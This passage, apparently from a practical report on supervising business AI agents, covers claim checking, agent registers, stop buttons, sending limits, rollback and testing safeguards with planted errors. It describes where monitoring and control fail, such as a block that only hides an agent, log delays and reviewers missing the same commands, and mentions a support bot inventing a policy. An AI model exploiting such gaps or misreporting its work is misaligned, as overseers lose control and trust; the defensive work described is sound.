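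Suppose the agent writes, "You can return the lamp until the end of the summer, and we'll pay the postage." A claim checker first splits the reply into separate claims. For each one, it looks for a relevant passage in the current policy and in the customer's order, and then a model judges whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. For this reply, the result might be:

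```
Return possible until the end of the summer
    contradicted: "within 30 days of delivery"
The company pays the return postage
    not found: the policy doesn't mention postage
```

Ordinary software should do part of this work. It can confirm that the quoted words appear in the policy, since the checking model might invent a passage, and calculate that 30 days from delivery on 2 June is 2 July. The permission layer sends the reply only if the checker found support for every claim. If the policy contradicts a claim, the reply goes back to the agent for a new draft. If no passage matches a claim, the claim goes to an employee, because the policy may not cover it.

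The same check could have helped Air Canada, whose chatbot linked to the page that contradicted its answer. But the check depends on the company having one current policy. If an old version is still in the document collection, the checker may find support for a deadline that the company has abolished.

It also tests only what the reply contains, so it can miss an important omission. "You can return the lamp within 30 days" agrees with the policy, but if the policy excludes installed lamps, the reply misleads a customer who has already installed hers. For common questions, the company can list the conditions that an answer has to mention and have the checker look for those too.

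Some cases should go to a person even if the reply passes every check, such as when a customer disputes an answer for the second time. Leaving this decision to the agent is risky. Sierra observed that GPT-5.5 looked up the right procedure for involving a colleague when customers became frustrated, while weaker models carried on as before. Fixed triggers in the software work with either kind of model. The employee should receive the conversation, the agent's draft and any claims that failed the checks, so the customer doesn't have to explain everything again.

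A sudden run of questions that no policy answers is also worth an alert. At Cursor, questions about unexpected logouts pointed to a technical fault, which a person could have reported to the engineers.

### How accurate automated claim checking is

The best recent measurement comes from the grading of the accounting tasks. Benchek and colleagues used a model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to decide whether each answer met each criterion. The model agreed with the majority view of three experts in 97.1 percent of the 1,687 decisions compared. It passed 28 of the 867 criteria that the experts judged unmet, a miss rate of 3.2 percent, and failed 21 of the 820 that they judged met, a false block rate of 2.6 percent. The experts were unanimous on only 89 percent of the criteria.

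If the customer agent writes 60 free replies a day with three claims each, a checker with these error rates would catch nearly all the false claims and wrongly stop four or five correct ones a day.

That is probably too optimistic for most companies, because the grading model's task was easier. An accountant had already written down what a correct answer contained, such as a total of exactly 23,500 dollars. A return deadline in a clear policy is almost as definite a standard to check against. When a question depends on three documents and an exception, nobody has worked out the answer in advance, so the checker has to.

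Models do worse when they have to find the problem on their own. In the *FinBalance* cases with contradictory documents, the six models detected that something was wrong in 1,110 of 1,380 attempts (80 percent) and identified the right contradiction in 72 percent. They did best with conflicting bank balances and worse with tax rules. Every one of these cases contained a contradiction, so the figures don't show how often the models would raise a false alarm.

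AI models give the weakest results when asked a very general question. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to judge how much two versions of a document differed in meaning. Its scores explained at most a quarter of the variation in the damage measured by their specialized software. That software breaks each kind of document into its parts, so in a recipe it treats a change from 200 to 800 grams of butter as serious and ignores a change in the order of ingredients.

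A company will therefore get more from asking a model whether the return deadline in a reply matches a quoted sentence than from asking whether the reply is accurate. The model has less to overlook when the question is narrow, and an employee can quickly check the answer.

### Does a second model make the same mistakes?

A model that checks another model's work may make the same mistakes. Models from different companies are trained on similar texts, and the checker often reads the same documents as the agent. If both misapply an accounting rule, the checker will confirm the error, and the reviewer may trust the report more than if it hadn't been checked.

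The accounting tests partly support the objection. In one task, a company had signed a lease with a new tenant. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which come from different developers, both reported that lease's floor area as the company's total. In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 booked the same wrong cost variance, which they had taken from the same source.

The models' failures overlap considerably, but far from completely. Claude Fable 5 completely solved about 32 of the 160 tasks in at least one of its eight attempts, and Muse Spark 1.1 solved about 34. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 18 (14 percent) of the roughly 128 tasks that Claude Fable 5 never solved. If their failures were unrelated, we would expect it to solve about 21 percent of them. Some of this overlap must come from tasks that are hard for all models.

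These numbers probably understate what a second model can contribute, because it can help catch an error without knowing the right answer. If two models produce different wrong totals, the disagreement is enough reason to send the report to an accountant. The error goes undetected when both models produce the same wrong total, and Benchek and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

The information given to the checker may matter as much as the choice of model. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models could identify errors in financial statements when they also received the underlying transactions, but were weaker at explaining the errors and citing the relevant accounting standard. In the refund example, a second model that received the summary and the sales table would have no basis for questioning the figure of 100,000 euros. Even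 the same model might notice the mistake if it received the list of refunds and the company's definition of revenue.

Asking a model for more drafts corrects fewer errors than showing it what an outside calculation found wrong. Tumpati and colleagues took 45 cases in which Gemini 3 Flash had written the right entries but the wrong balance sheet. They generated three new answers for each case, and software chose among them by comparing each balance sheet with the entries in the same answer. The chosen balance sheet was right in 29 percent of cases. When software instead showed the model where its original balance sheet and entries disagreed, one revision corrected 84 percent.

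For the same reason, a company should use ordinary software to check anything with a definite value and keep the second model for statements that software can't interpret. Two of the strongest models in the test missed the lease mistake, but comparing the total floor area with the previous month's would probably have exposed it.

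## Watching agents at work, stopping them and undoing mistakes

Some mistakes will get past every check. The damage they do then depends on how soon someone notices, how quickly that person can stop the agent and how much of its work the company can undo. Agent-level supervision deals with all three. It means overseeing each agent as a unit, with its own entry in a register, an owner, a record of its runs, alerts and a way to suspend it.

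### The register, the owner and the run record

A register lists every agent the company uses. The customer agent's entry could look like this:

```
Agent          customer replies and refunds, version 14
Owner          Ingrid Olsen, head of support (deputy: Tom Weber)
Connections    tickets, orders, mail, payment system
Acts alone on  fixed replies, refunds up to 50 euros
Next review    1 March
To stop it     disable its mail and payment accounts; IT duty desk
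```

The last line matters most on a Friday evening, when the person who built the agent may not answer the phone.

The owner is answerable for what the agent does, receives its alerts and has the authority to suspend it. An agent can easily remain in use after its owner leaves the company. Microsoft gives this as one reason for a central register, and its own register identifies agents whose creators have left. An administrator can then assign a new owner, although Microsoft supports this for shared agents only if they were built with Agent Builder or Copilot Studio. The new owner also gets access to every file the old one uploaded. If a departing finance manager had uploaded a salary table, whoever the administrator chose as the new owner would be able to see those salaries.

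Owners should confirm now and then that the agent is still needed and that its access still fits its job. In May 2026, a Microsoft employee said that companies could require these reviews in Agent 365, Microsoft's product for supervising agents, but that people still did them manually.

A run record shows what started a run, which version of the agent carried it out, each tool call with its parameters, any approvals and the final output. If the reporting agent leaves the refunds out of weekly revenue, the record shows that it queried the sales table but not the refunds. Without the record, an accountant could spend an afternoon looking for a mistake in correct sales figures.

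OpenAI's compliance interface provides the full configuration of each workspace agent, a log of every change to it and a trace, or step-by-step record, of every run. Only Enterprise and Edu customers can use the interface. The log is append-only, so new events can't overwrite old ones, but OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* gives a retention period of 30 days. If a customer complains about a refund after six weeks, the company will have the relevant log entries only if it exported them within those 30 days.

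Run records need their own access limits. A full record can include the tickets and tables the agent read, so an employee who isn't allowed to open payroll may find payroll figures in the record.

### Features that observe and features that block

Agent 365 went on general sale on 1 May 2026. On 17 November, at its Ignite conference, Microsoft (2026) announced that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents in it. The figure doesn't show how many of those agents still run, have an attentive owner or ever contact a customer.

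The register can include agents from other companies' platforms. Once an administrator connects a platform, Agent 365 lists that platform's agents with their owners and tools. For some platforms, it also shows what people asked an agent to do, which tools the agent called and whether it succeeded. At Ignite, Microsoft extended Entra Agent ID to agents from more platforms, including Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI, and planned to finish the rollout in December.

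Product announcements tend to mix features that show an agent's actions with features that can prevent them. They also tend to mix features already on sale with previews, which may still change. The table separates these for Microsoft, using announcements from its launch in May and from Ignite. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) covers the security product Defender.

| Feature | Observes or blocks | Status when announced |
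|---|---|---|
| Supervision of agents that act for a user or work in the background | Mainly observes | Released, May |
| Supervision of agents that take part in a team's work | Mainly observes | Preview, May |
| Limits on the websites that Copilot Studio agents can reach | Blocks | Released, May |
| Stopping coding agents on employees' computers when they behave maliciously | Blocks | Preview planned for June |
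| Identities for agents from other platforms | Lets administrators withdraw access | Preview, November |
| A continuously updated view of each agent's risk | Observes | Preview, November |
| Security assessments of agents built on Amazon's, Google's and Anthropic's platforms | Observes | Preview, November |

According to the trade site Cloud Wars, Defender can block an agent's call to an email server and raise an alert if the agent abuses its access. This is the most relevant blocking feature for the customer agent, but it doesn't help when an ordinary reply contains a mistake, because the call doesn't look like abuse.

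Salesforce's supervision tools are designed for customer service. *Announcing Live AI Agent Monitoring for Supervisors*, on the community site UnofficialSF, explains that conversations in which an AI agent needed help used to go straight to a human colleague without the supervisor seeing them. Supervisors can now follow the AI agent's conversations live in their usual view. Salesforce's *Empower Your Team with Real-Time Supervision* describes this view, which also has reports on past weeks and months. In Salesforce's separate Command Center, managers can set alerts for unexpected behaviour and trace a conversation turn by turn. All of these features only monitor the agent, so if it promises a discount, a supervisor still has to step in after the customer has read the promise.

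### A stop button that only hides the agent

Blocking an agent may not stop it completely. Microsoft's admin center has a "Block" button, but Microsoft warns that for agents built in Foundry, its developer platform, blocking only keeps people from reaching the agent through Teams and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The agent remains fully functional elsewhere. If developers built the reporting agent in Foundry and it posts to Slack, it could still post its summary there on Friday after a manager blocks it on Thursday.

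"Stop" shuts down the computing resources behind the agent, making it unavailable everywhere. It works only for agents that a developer has published as an application. The administrator also needs a role in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which administrators of the company directory don't automatically have. If the application serves several organizations, stopping it affects them all. Someone should check these points in a drill.

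Microsoft advises administrators to prefer stopping an agent to deleting it, because they can't reverse a deletion. Deleting an agent made with Agent Builder also deletes its files, including any that would have explained the mistake.

Business Tech Navigator reports that administrators can instantly suspend OpenAI's workspace agents. OpenAI's April security overview mentions only unpublishing and deleting agents, and doesn't explain what happens to a run already in progress. A company can test this with a harmless agent that posts the time in a private channel every minute.

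It is often safer to disable the account through which the agent sends mail or pays refunds than to stop the agent itself. This works whichever platform the agent runs on, as long as the agent has its own account. But some services keep accepting a token they have already issued until it expires, even after the account is disabled, so the company should check that the agent's next message fails.

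### One hundred and fifty messages before the alert

According to OpenAI's April document, 99 percent of events appear in the compliance log less than 30 minutes after they happen. Most probably appear sooner, since each log file covers about ten minutes, but a company planning for delays should assume 30 minutes.

Suppose an agent starts sending a wrong message to five customers a minute. In 30 minutes it sends 150 messages, all before an alert built on these logs can fire. The software that reads the logs may run only every five minutes, and an employee may need ten minutes to read the alert and disable the mail account:

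messages sent = rate × (log delay + checking interval + reaction time) = 5 × (30 + 5 + 10) = 225

A faster log shortens only part of the delay before an agent is stopped. OpenAI provides a real-time stream of events for developers who build on its Agents API, a different product, and Salesforce promises "near real-time" monitoring in *Agentforce Observability*. Even if the log delay and the checking interval both fell to zero, the agent would still send 50 messages in the ten minutes the employee takes to react. At night the reaction might take eight hours, during which the agent would send 2,400 messages.

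The company can instead limit how many messages the agent can send before someone reacts. The customer agent sends 260 replies a day, or about 33 an hour over an eight-hour day. A limit of 40 messages in any 60 minutes would rarely delay its normal work, and it would reduce the 225 wrong messages to 40. The limit has to apply to a rolling hour, because if the count restarted at ten o'clock, the agent could send 40 messages just before ten and 40 just after. It also has to count recipients rather than tool calls, since a single call may address a whole mailing list.

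A second option is to hold outgoing mail. If the mail system holds every message for 30 minutes, after 45 minutes only the messages from the first 15 have gone out, and the employee can delete the rest. A 60-minute hold would catch them all. But every customer would then wait an hour for an answer, which is tolerable for a question about an invoice but not in a live chat. A company could hold only the replies the agent writes in its own words.

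The third is an automatic stop, which doesn't depend on an employee. The gateway or mail system counts messages as it sends them, without waiting for a log, and disables the agent's account when it tries to send a 21st message within ten minutes. At five messages a minute, that happens after about four minutes. The agent normally sends five or six messages in ten minutes, so false alarms should be rare except when many customers need messages at once, such as after a courier loses a vanload of parcels.

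| Safeguard | Wrong messages that reach customers |
|---|---|
| Alert from the log, then an employee | 225 |
| Limit of 40 messages in any 60 minutes | 40 |
| 30-minute hold on outgoing mail | 75 |
| 60-minute hold on outgoing mail | 0 |
| Automatic stop after 20 messages in ten minutes | 20 |

The last two work well together. If the automatic stop also freezes the held mail, the 20 messages stay unsent and the employee has time to decide what to do with them.

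Some platforms let a company's software disable an agent directly. Notion's *Update agent status* describes a command that disables an agent in its workspace product, and Notion's *Manage Custom Agents with the Admin API* explains how to list all agents with their creators, access and last run. A short program could combine the two and disable any agent that behaves oddly. It could also disable the wrong agent, so using it should trigger an alert too.

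OpenAI guarantees that each event in its logs will arrive at least once, so some may arrive twice. Software that counts these events should count each identifier only once, or it could raise an alert over messages that nobody sent.

An agent that gives three customers a day the wrong return deadline would not trigger any of these limits, because its volume is normal. The company will find the mistake only through complaints or by reading some of the replies. If 2 percent of replies contain a serious error, an employee who reads 20 random replies a week has about a one in three chance of seeing one that week (1 − 0.98²⁰).

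### How people supervise agents in practice

The best data on human supervision of agents come from programming. In a February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that experienced users give the agent more freedom and also interrupt it more. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and this share rises to more than 40 percent after about 750 sessions. According to Blockchain News, users also go from interrupting about 5 percent of turns (single stretches of the agent's work) to roughly 9 percent.

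People read these numbers differently. Anthropic's summary, reproduced in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, describes users who stop reviewing each action and intervene when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The intervention rate nearly doubles with experience, but even experienced users interrupt only about one turn in eleven.

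Part of the rise in interruptions may come from a change in how users stop the agent rather than from greater attention. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing one, but a user who has switched approvals off has to interrupt it. Anthropic points out that manual approval is the default, so some of the growth in automatic approval may come from people adjusting the settings to suit their preferences. The rates also don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

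Even for experienced staff, watching a customer agent is not a safe substitute for approving its messages. Interrupting the agent after a bad reply prevents only the next one, whereas a programmer can interrupt a coding agent and restore the old version of the file it edited. Watching suits the reporting agent better while it gathers data, because nothing has left the company yet.

Someone also needs time to watch the agents. The *Harvard Business Review* has proposed a new job, the agent manager, who sets an agent's targets, checks its output and audits its decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight*. It is unclear how many agents one manager can handle. Observe.AI, which sells call-centre software, advertises a ratio of one supervisor to 50 agents on its page *Supervisor Agent*, but there seems to be no independent study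 to compare this with.

A company can estimate its own number from the alerts:

agents per supervisor = time available ÷ (alerts per agent × time per alert)

One person with two hours a day for supervision can oversee ten agents if each agent raises two alerts a day and each alert takes six minutes to review. This estimate assumes that the agents fail independently. If all ten use the same model and an update causes each to raise five alerts in one morning, the supervisor has five hours of alerts to review, and the agents keep working in the meantime unless something stops them automatically.

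There is little good evidence from real incidents about how well monitoring works. Customers' complaints exposed a device policy that Cursor's support bot had invented, so any monitoring the company had didn't prevent the damage. There seems to be no well-documented public case from 2025 or 2026 in which monitoring stopped a reporting or customer agent partway through a harmful run. Such a success would attract little attention, so the lack of known cases doesn't show that monitoring fails, but a company that buys monitoring products is relying more on their design than on their results.

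### When every agent stays within its remit

Supervisors who check each agent separately can miss harm caused by the agents' combined actions. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a technology company with agents in four systems. When a sales agent closes a deal, a second agent books the revenue, a third buys outside services to fulfil the contract and a fourth updates the salesperson's commission. Every agent has suitable permissions and passes its access review. After nine months, an internal audit finds 87 deals on which the company paid more in commission than it earned.

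Acciarri and Sullivan work at the consulting firm PwC, which advises companies on such controls, and they don't name the company. Their account is best treated as a scenario, but the arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Suppose a contract brings in 10,000 euros and the commission is 20 percent of that:

| System | What its agent does | What a check in that system sees |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Closes a deal for 10,000 euros | A valid contract |
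| Accounting | Books 10,000 euros of revenue | An entry that matches the contract |
| Purchasing | Orders services for 8,500 euros | A purchase within its limit |
| Payroll | Pays a commission of 2,000 euros | The correct percentage |

The deal leaves 1,500 euros after paying for the outside services, so the company loses 500 euros. No single system contains both the 8,500 and the 2,000.

When a commission plan ignores costs, the plan itself is largely to blame for the losses. It would lose money with human clerks too, and ordinary automation could repeat the loss just as consistently. But using agents removes the clerk who handles both the purchase and the commission and questions what is happening.

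Acciarri and Sullivan recommend giving each transaction one identifier that all the systems share, so that the company can follow it from the first contact to the last booking. They also recommend assessing separation of duties across the whole chain and treating the software that coordinates the agents as a critical system. With a shared identifier, software can compare the commission with what the deal earns after costs. But in their scenario, the costs become fully visible only after the revenue is booked, so a check at the time of the commission would show a profit of 10,000 euros and the payment would go through. The company has to wait for the purchase order, or repeat the check later and have the right to correct the commission.

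A smaller version of this could involve the customer agent. It might refund 45 euros for a broken lamp while a warehouse agent, reading the same complaint, sends a new lamp. Each action follows the policy, but together they compensate the customer twice. To prevent this, both agents need to record their actions under the same complaint number and check that record before they act.

### What a company can undo

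Several products offer ways to undo what an agent has done, but they restore different things. OpenAI lets builders republish an earlier version of an agent. Help Net Security's *Druva helps restore AI agents without rolling back entire environments* (2026) describes a backup service that can restore a single Copilot Studio agent with its configuration. Help Net Security's *Rubrik Configuration Resilience rolls back unauthorized Microsoft 365 changes* (2026) describes a tool that can reverse every change one account has made to a company's Microsoft 365 settings, which would help if an agent had loosened file-sharing rules.

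All three restore settings, but they don't recall emails the agent has sent or reverse refunds it has issued. Restoring an old version can also bring back problems that were already fixed, such as a connection to payroll that somebody removed last month. OpenAI tells companies to define their own rollback and incident procedures before they widely introduce agents that can write to other systems.

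In the accounts, the usual remedy is a reversing entry. Suppose the month-end agent has booked a 6,000 euro refund as a marketing expense. The accountant leaves the wrong entry in place, books its exact opposite and then books the refund correctly:

| Entry | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry | Marketing 6,000 | Bank 6,000 |
| Reversing entry | Bank 6,000 | Marketing 6,000 |
| Correct entry | Customer refunds 6,000 | Bank 6,000 |

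The totals are now right, and an auditor can see what happened. Restoring yesterday's copy of the ledger would also remove the mistake, but it would delete everything other people have booked since.

A wrong report needs a correction that its readers will notice. If the reporting agent has announced revenue of 100,000 euros instead of 94,000, silently editing the post leaves everyone who has read it with the wrong number. The owner should post a correction in the same channel with both figures and the reason, and speak to any manager who has acted on the wrong figure. The owner should also correct the stored figure. Otherwise, if next week's revenue is 97,000 euros, the agent would report a fall of 3 percent when revenue rose by 3.2 percent.

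Messages are the hardest to undo. Some mail systems can withdraw an email from colleagues' mailboxes, but a company can't count on retrieving one from a customer's. It can send a correction if the message was false, but that won't help if the message disclosed another customer's address. The company may also have to keep a promise that the customer has relied on, as Air Canada did.

### After a wrong mass mailing

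Suppose an agent is meant to remind 2,300 customers of the 30-day return period but writes 60 days instead. When an employee notices, 1,700 emails have gone out and 600 are still waiting in the mail system, so the order of the next steps matters.

1. Stop the sending. The employee disables the agent's mail account and also freezes the mail queue, because stopping the agent doesn't stop messages it has already handed over. This saves 600 customers from the mistake. The employee can tell the agent's owner afterwards.
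2. Save the evidence. Someone exports the run record, the agent's current version and the mail system's delivery list before anyone changes or deletes the agent.
3. Find out who received what. The delivery list is the right source, since the agent's own summary may report 2,300 messages sent. The company also checks whether the emails contained anyone else's data.
4. Decide what the company owes. Here the managers choose between honouring the 60 days for the 1,700 customers and correcting the date, and a lawyer should advise on whether they have a choice. If personal data has leaked, the GDPR generally gives the company 72 hours from when it learns of the breach to notify the authority, unless a risk to the people concerned is unlikely, so this question can't wait until Monday.
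5. Inform the support staff. They will get the first calls, and they need one agreed answer before the correction goes out.
6. Send the correction. A person writes it, and a second person checks the text and the list of 1,700 recipients. A correction to all 2,300 would confuse the 600 who never saw the mistake. A first batch of 20 shows whether the names and dates are right.
7. Repair and restart. The owner finds the cause, tests the repaired agent on the same task and restarts it with a lower sending limit for the first few days.

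Until somebody knows why the agent wrote 60 days, it may get the date wrong again. A company in a hurry runs this risk if it skips from the first step to the sixth and has the same agent write the apology.

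## Testing how much the safeguards catch together

A company has to test a new agent before it sends its first real message, and a repaired agent before restarting it after a wrong mass mailing. The test should cover the agent and its safeguards together, since customers receive only the mistakes that get past every safeguard. It can run in four stages, and customers see nothing until the last one.

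### From old tickets to real customers

The company first gives the customer agent a few hundred closed tickets in a copy of its systems and compares the agent's replies and refunds with what employees did at the time. The copy has to show each account as it was when the ticket arrived, or the agent may see that someone has already paid the refund. Where the agent and the employee disagree, an experienced colleague decides who was right, because employees make mistakes too.

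*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer service agent in live use whose developers work this way. They draw cases from records of real conversations for human review and for replay, and they run the replays before adopting any update. This keeps the test close to what customers currently ask.

Old tickets may contain few serious errors, so testers then plant some. If a tester hides an instruction in a ticket and the agent ignores it, the safeguards have nothing to stop. To measure the safeguards, the tester inserts a complete tool call containing an error, as if the agent had written it. Each bad call should be paired with a similar harmless one, to show whether a safeguard detects the error or blocks every call of that kind.

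| Kind of error | Planted tool call | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| Scope error | Changes a delivery address | Explains how the customer can change the address |
| Target error | Refunds 45 euros to the wrong Ms Novak | Refunds 45 euros to the right Ms Novak |
| Content error | Promises 60 days for returns | States the correct 30 days |
| Disclosure error | Sends another customer's order history | Sends the customer's own order history |

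The employees who approve messages should know that the company plants errors, but not when. They will read more carefully than usual if every third message is bad, so planting two errors a day among the 60 held replies is better than planting 20. At two a day, collecting results on 50 errors takes 25 working days. The mail system has to recognize planted messages by a hidden identifier and discard them, even if a reviewer approves them.

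Next, the agent works on current tickets with sending, refunds and all other write actions switched off. Employees answer the customers without seeing the agent's drafts, because the drafts could influence their replies. This stage shows how many messages the safeguards would hold on a busy Monday and how long the queue would get.

Finally, the company releases the agent to a small share of customers. *A/B Agent* (2026), a paper on software that recommends items to users, tested each new strategy on 10 percent of real traffic and compared it with a control group of the same size. For support tickets, the control group can be customers whose tickets employees answer. The company should assign customers to the two groups at random and keep each customer in one group, so that nobody gets one answer from the agent and another from an employee.

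Some errors take weeks to surface. If an agent tells a customer she has 60 days instead of 30 to return a lamp, she may not learn of the mistake until she tries to return it in week six. A first week without complaints is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards are working.

### What to record

For each safeguard, the company should record the catch rate, the false block rate, the delay it adds and the employee time it uses. The longest delays matter as well as the average, because a few replies can wait all weekend even when the average delay is ten minutes.

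Tests of agent security often focus on how many attacks a safeguard stops. In their September 2026 review, Surapani and colleagues note that a safeguard that blocks everything would get a perfect score on this measure but make the agent useless. They want tests to measure both security and useful work on the same realistic tasks, and they complain that studies almost always omit the false block rate. Counting attacks also misses mistakes that business agents can make without any attacker, such as promising the wrong return deadline.

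The review also outlines test scenarios that a company can adapt. In one, a user gives an agent access to a database for an hour but withdraws it after 45 minutes. Queries before then must succeed, and a query at minute 50 must fail. The tester also checks what happens to a query that is running when the user withdraws access. The equivalent for the customer agent is a refund that is still queued when a manager withdraws the agent's permission to pay it.

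### Why catch rates don't multiply

If a content check misses 20 percent of errors and an employee misses 30 percent, 6 percent (20 percent of 30 percent) should get past both, provided their misses are unrelated. If the employee tends to miss the same errors as the content check, as many as 20 percent can get through.

Anthropic's August 2026 study of paid testers can be used to measure this overlap, because people and the automated reviewer judged the same dangerous commands.

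| | People blocked it | People approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the misses had been independent, the two together would have caught about 90.5 percent of the commands:

1 − (116 ÷ 1,053) × (910 ÷ 1,053) ≈ 0.905

Together they actually caught 943, or 89.6 percent. The gap from the expected total looks small only because the automated reviewer caught most of the commands on its own. People caught 13.6 percent of all the commands, so if their catches were independent of the reviewer's, we would expect them to catch about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught only 6, or 5 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a hundred such studies.

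Anthropic doesn't report which commands got past both. Some may have looked harmless to both people and software. The study may also overstate what the pair would catch in practice, because the testers didn't know that a reviewer would check the commands too, so they couldn't rely on it.

These were programming commands, so the 5 percent doesn't carry over to customer messages. But a company can measure its own overlap by running the safeguards in log-only mode, so that each one judges every planted error, including those an earlier safeguard would have blocked.

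### A month of 10,000 messages

Suppose a company's agent writes 10,000 messages a month (400 on each of 25 working days), and 200 of those 10,000 contain an error. The example has 50 errors of each kind, to avoid guessing which kind is most common. All the numbers are assumptions. Each safeguard's catch rate is the share it catches of the errors that reach it, so the example doesn't assume that the safeguards miss errors independently of each other.

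| Safeguard | Assumed catch rates: scope, target, content, disclosure | Scope errors left | Target errors left | Content errors left | Disclosure errors left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Access limits | 80%, 0%, 0%, 60% | 10 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 130 |
| Action rules | 80%, 80%, 0%, 50% | 2 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 72 |
| Approval of the riskiest 1,500 messages | 50%, 50%, 30%, 50% | 1 | 5 | 35 | 5 | 46 |
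| Content check | 0%, 0%, 60%, 40% | 1 | 5 | 14 | 3 | 23 |

Of the 23 errors that reach customers, 14 are content errors. Access limits and action rules stop no content errors, so these make up 50 of the 72 errors left when approval begins. In a real company, content errors would probably also be a larger share of the errors at the start. With 140 content errors and 20 of each other kind, the same catch rates would leave about 43 errors, 39 of them content errors.

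The result depends heavily on the content check. If it caught 90 percent of the content errors that reached it, only three or four would remain, and target errors would be the largest group. A company should measure the check's catch rate before spending money on tighter access limits, which would change little here.

The example also shows how much employee time each safeguard takes per error stopped. At two minutes a message, approving 1,500 messages takes 50 hours and stops 26 errors, or nearly two hours per error. If the content check wrongly stops 3 percent of harmless messages, employees must release about 290 of them, which takes almost ten hours. The check stops 23 errors, so it takes about 25 minutes per error.

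The company still has a reason to keep approval, because six of the 26 errors that reviewers stop are scope and target errors, which the content check can't catch under these assumptions. The company has to run the content check on the other 20 to find out how many it would catch.

### How many messages to check

A small sample can make a faulty agent look safe. If an employee checks 300 random messages and finds no error, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent. At that rate, a sample of 300 contains no errors about 5 percent of the time:

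0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three. When a sample contains no errors, three divided by the sample size gives the highest plausible error rate, with 95 percent confidence. A limit of 1 percent would allow 100 bad messages a month at a company that sends 10,000. To bring the limit down to 0.1 percent, the employee would have to check 3,000 messages without finding an error, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each.

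In the example above, 23 of the 10,000 messages still contain an error after all the checks. A random sample of 300 messages would include none of them about half the time.

Planted errors give more information per message than random samples because each one tests the safeguards. If a safeguard catches 40 of 50 planted errors, its true catch rate for errors of that kind could be from about 67 to 89 percent. If it catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to between 74 and 85 percent. Planted errors can't show how often the agent makes mistakes by itself, so the company needs random samples too.

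These calculations assume that the employee recognizes every error, which requires opening the orders. They also assume that the sample resembles the agent's work, so a sample of three hundred questions about late parcels is of little use for judging how well the safeguards catch errors about returns.

The reporting agent writes only 52 summaries a year, so collecting 300 would take almost six years. Most of the evidence about it therefore has to come from replaying past Fridays with planted errors, such as a missing refund or a region counted twice. Approving one summary a week takes so little time that there is hardly any reason to stop.

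### Giving the agent more freedom and taking it back

Before seeing any test results, a company should decide for each kind of message what result would justify giving the agent more freedom. Suppose the agent writes 20 replies a day that only give a delivery date. If 300 randomly chosen replies of this kind contain no errors, the agent probably gets no more than one date wrong every five days. If a wrong date costs about 10 euros in goodwill, the company can let the agent send these replies alone. The same test result wouldn't justify letting it offer compensation, where one mistake might cost hundreds of euros.

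The company should give the agent more freedom in steps, perhaps letting it send a tenth of these replies without prior approval and later half, while employees continue to check a random sample. It should base each step on the share of planted errors that reviewers catch rather than on a long run of approvals, because tired reviewers approve bad messages too.

Taking freedom away from an agent should be quicker than granting it. If the agent sends one customer another customer's address, it should go back to needing approval until somebody finds the cause. For milder errors, a fixed limit keeps managers from overreacting to a single bad reply. Suppose the company accepts an error rate of 1 percent and checks 100 random replies a week. If the true rate is 1 percent, four or more errors would appear in only about 2 percent of weeks, so that result is a good reason to restore approval. If the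 true rate had risen to 5 percent, the sample would contain four or more errors in about three weeks out of four.

Near misses are also worth tracking. If a rule suddenly starts blocking ten wrong refunds a day, that may be the only sign that the agent has got worse. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, has made a similar proposal to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC wants financial institutions to classify incidents and near misses in a common way and to record how long they take to detect, contain and reverse an agent's mistakes.

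### Why a small change needs a new test

Test results apply only to the version that the company tested. A new model may respond to the same prompt differently, and a new connection can give the agent data that earlier tests didn't include, such as payroll. Changing a safeguard can also affect the results. Even Anthropic's strengthened reviewer missed a few attacks that the old version had caught.

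*AURA* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses problems in recommendation software. Its developers keep numbered versions of their prompts, and before an upgrade they test the prompts again and compare the results with earlier ones. A company can do the same with its replayed tickets and planted tool calls, running them overnight. It needs to repeat the slower tests with reviewers only if the change affects what reviewers see or how much they have to read. The company should hide some of the planted errors from the people who adjust the agent, who might otherwise fix only those cases.

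In a research proposal, Surapani and colleagues suggest enforcing this technically. Software would calculate a fingerprint from the agent's model, prompt, tools and memory and tie the agent's login to it, so that any change would block the agent until someone authorized it again. Because the fingerprint includes memory, an agent that stores corrections as it works would need new authorization after almost every run. A company could leave the memory out of the fingerprint and test it separately.

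### Results from companies

It is hard to find published results from companies that measured errors before and after adding such safeguards. *Hierarchical Online Prompt Mutation with Dual-Loop Feedback for Guardrailed Evidence Document Generation* (2026) comes closest. It studies a system that writes evidence documents for disputes over purchases. The researchers compared several versions of the system on the same 600 real cases, and the full version produced the best documents and the largest reduction in problems.

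They caution that this wasn't a randomized test and can't by itself prove that the system improves results in live use. Most of the cases also concerned one kind of dispute, in which the buyer says the item doesn't match its description. And because the study compares ways of adapting the system's prompts, it provides little evidence about access limits or approval steps.

Vorwerck's customer stories about Anthropic's auto mode come from programming teams and focus on speed. According to them, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the earlier default, and an engineer at Gusto describes fewer prompts and higher productivity. None of the three companies gives error rates from before and after the change. Time between interruptions is a poor substitute for error rates, because a reviewer that allowed everything would make it even longer.

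### What a certificate covers

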